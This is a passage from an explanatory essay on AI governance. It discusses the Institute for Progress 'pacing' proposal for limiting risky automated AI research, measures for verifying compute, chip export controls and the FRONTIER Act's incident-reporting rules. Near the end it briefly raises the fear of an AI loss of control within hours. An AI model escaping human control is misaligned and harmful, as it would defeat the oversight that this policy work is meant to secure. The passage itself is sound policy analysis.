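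It defines the vague term "pacing." The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing applications in fields like medicine, making its models safer, or helping society defend itself against new dangers. For example, a company whose AI was designing and running most of the experiments for its next model might have to shift some of its computing power to testing the current one. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

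Unlike MAGIC's halt, pacing moves resources away from the riskiest work and lets the rest continue, so it is much easier to accept but also much weaker. The Institute for Progress has not yet set any thresholds, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where the resources go. An incentive might also fail when a company most wants to continue, because a large advance in automated research could be worth more to the company than anything the government offered.

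In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain how the government could prepare. Three of their five conditions are that a measure should be cheap or useful even if the danger turns out to be small, should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A merged national project would struggle to meet the last of these because it would concentrate so much power.

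Many of the measures would also help with a verified halt. The Institute for Progress proposes giving the government's AI testing center at least $84 million a year and having it lead a consortium with industry to develop ways to check what computers are doing. One project would be a fully verifiable data center. American officials would use the existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification. This work would show how far inspections could answer Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty, without committing the United States to one.

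The same program includes stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, meant to give the United States more time and more leverage over China. This is the nested reading without a central laboratory. As with Aschenbrenner's plan, China may see the controls as an attempt to win, and so discount the invitation to cooperate.

Some people who have helped to design laboratories also support oversight. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 plan for a joint project of middle-sized countries. In October 2026 he signed a letter from scientists calling for outside oversight of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a public laboratory would need outside oversight too.

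The FRONTIER Act shows how the government might use law to oversee dangerous systems before their release. According to Fist and colleagues, the version introduced in July 2026 would require developers to explain publicly how they assess risks before using a new model internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

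However, reports do not stop a training run or restrain a foreign developer, and 72 hours is far too long for someone who fears a loss of control within hours. Companies also need help against foreign spies, which the government can give without owning the project. The Institute for Progress proposes that agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights and try them out in a government facility, which would give private developers a tested design to copy.
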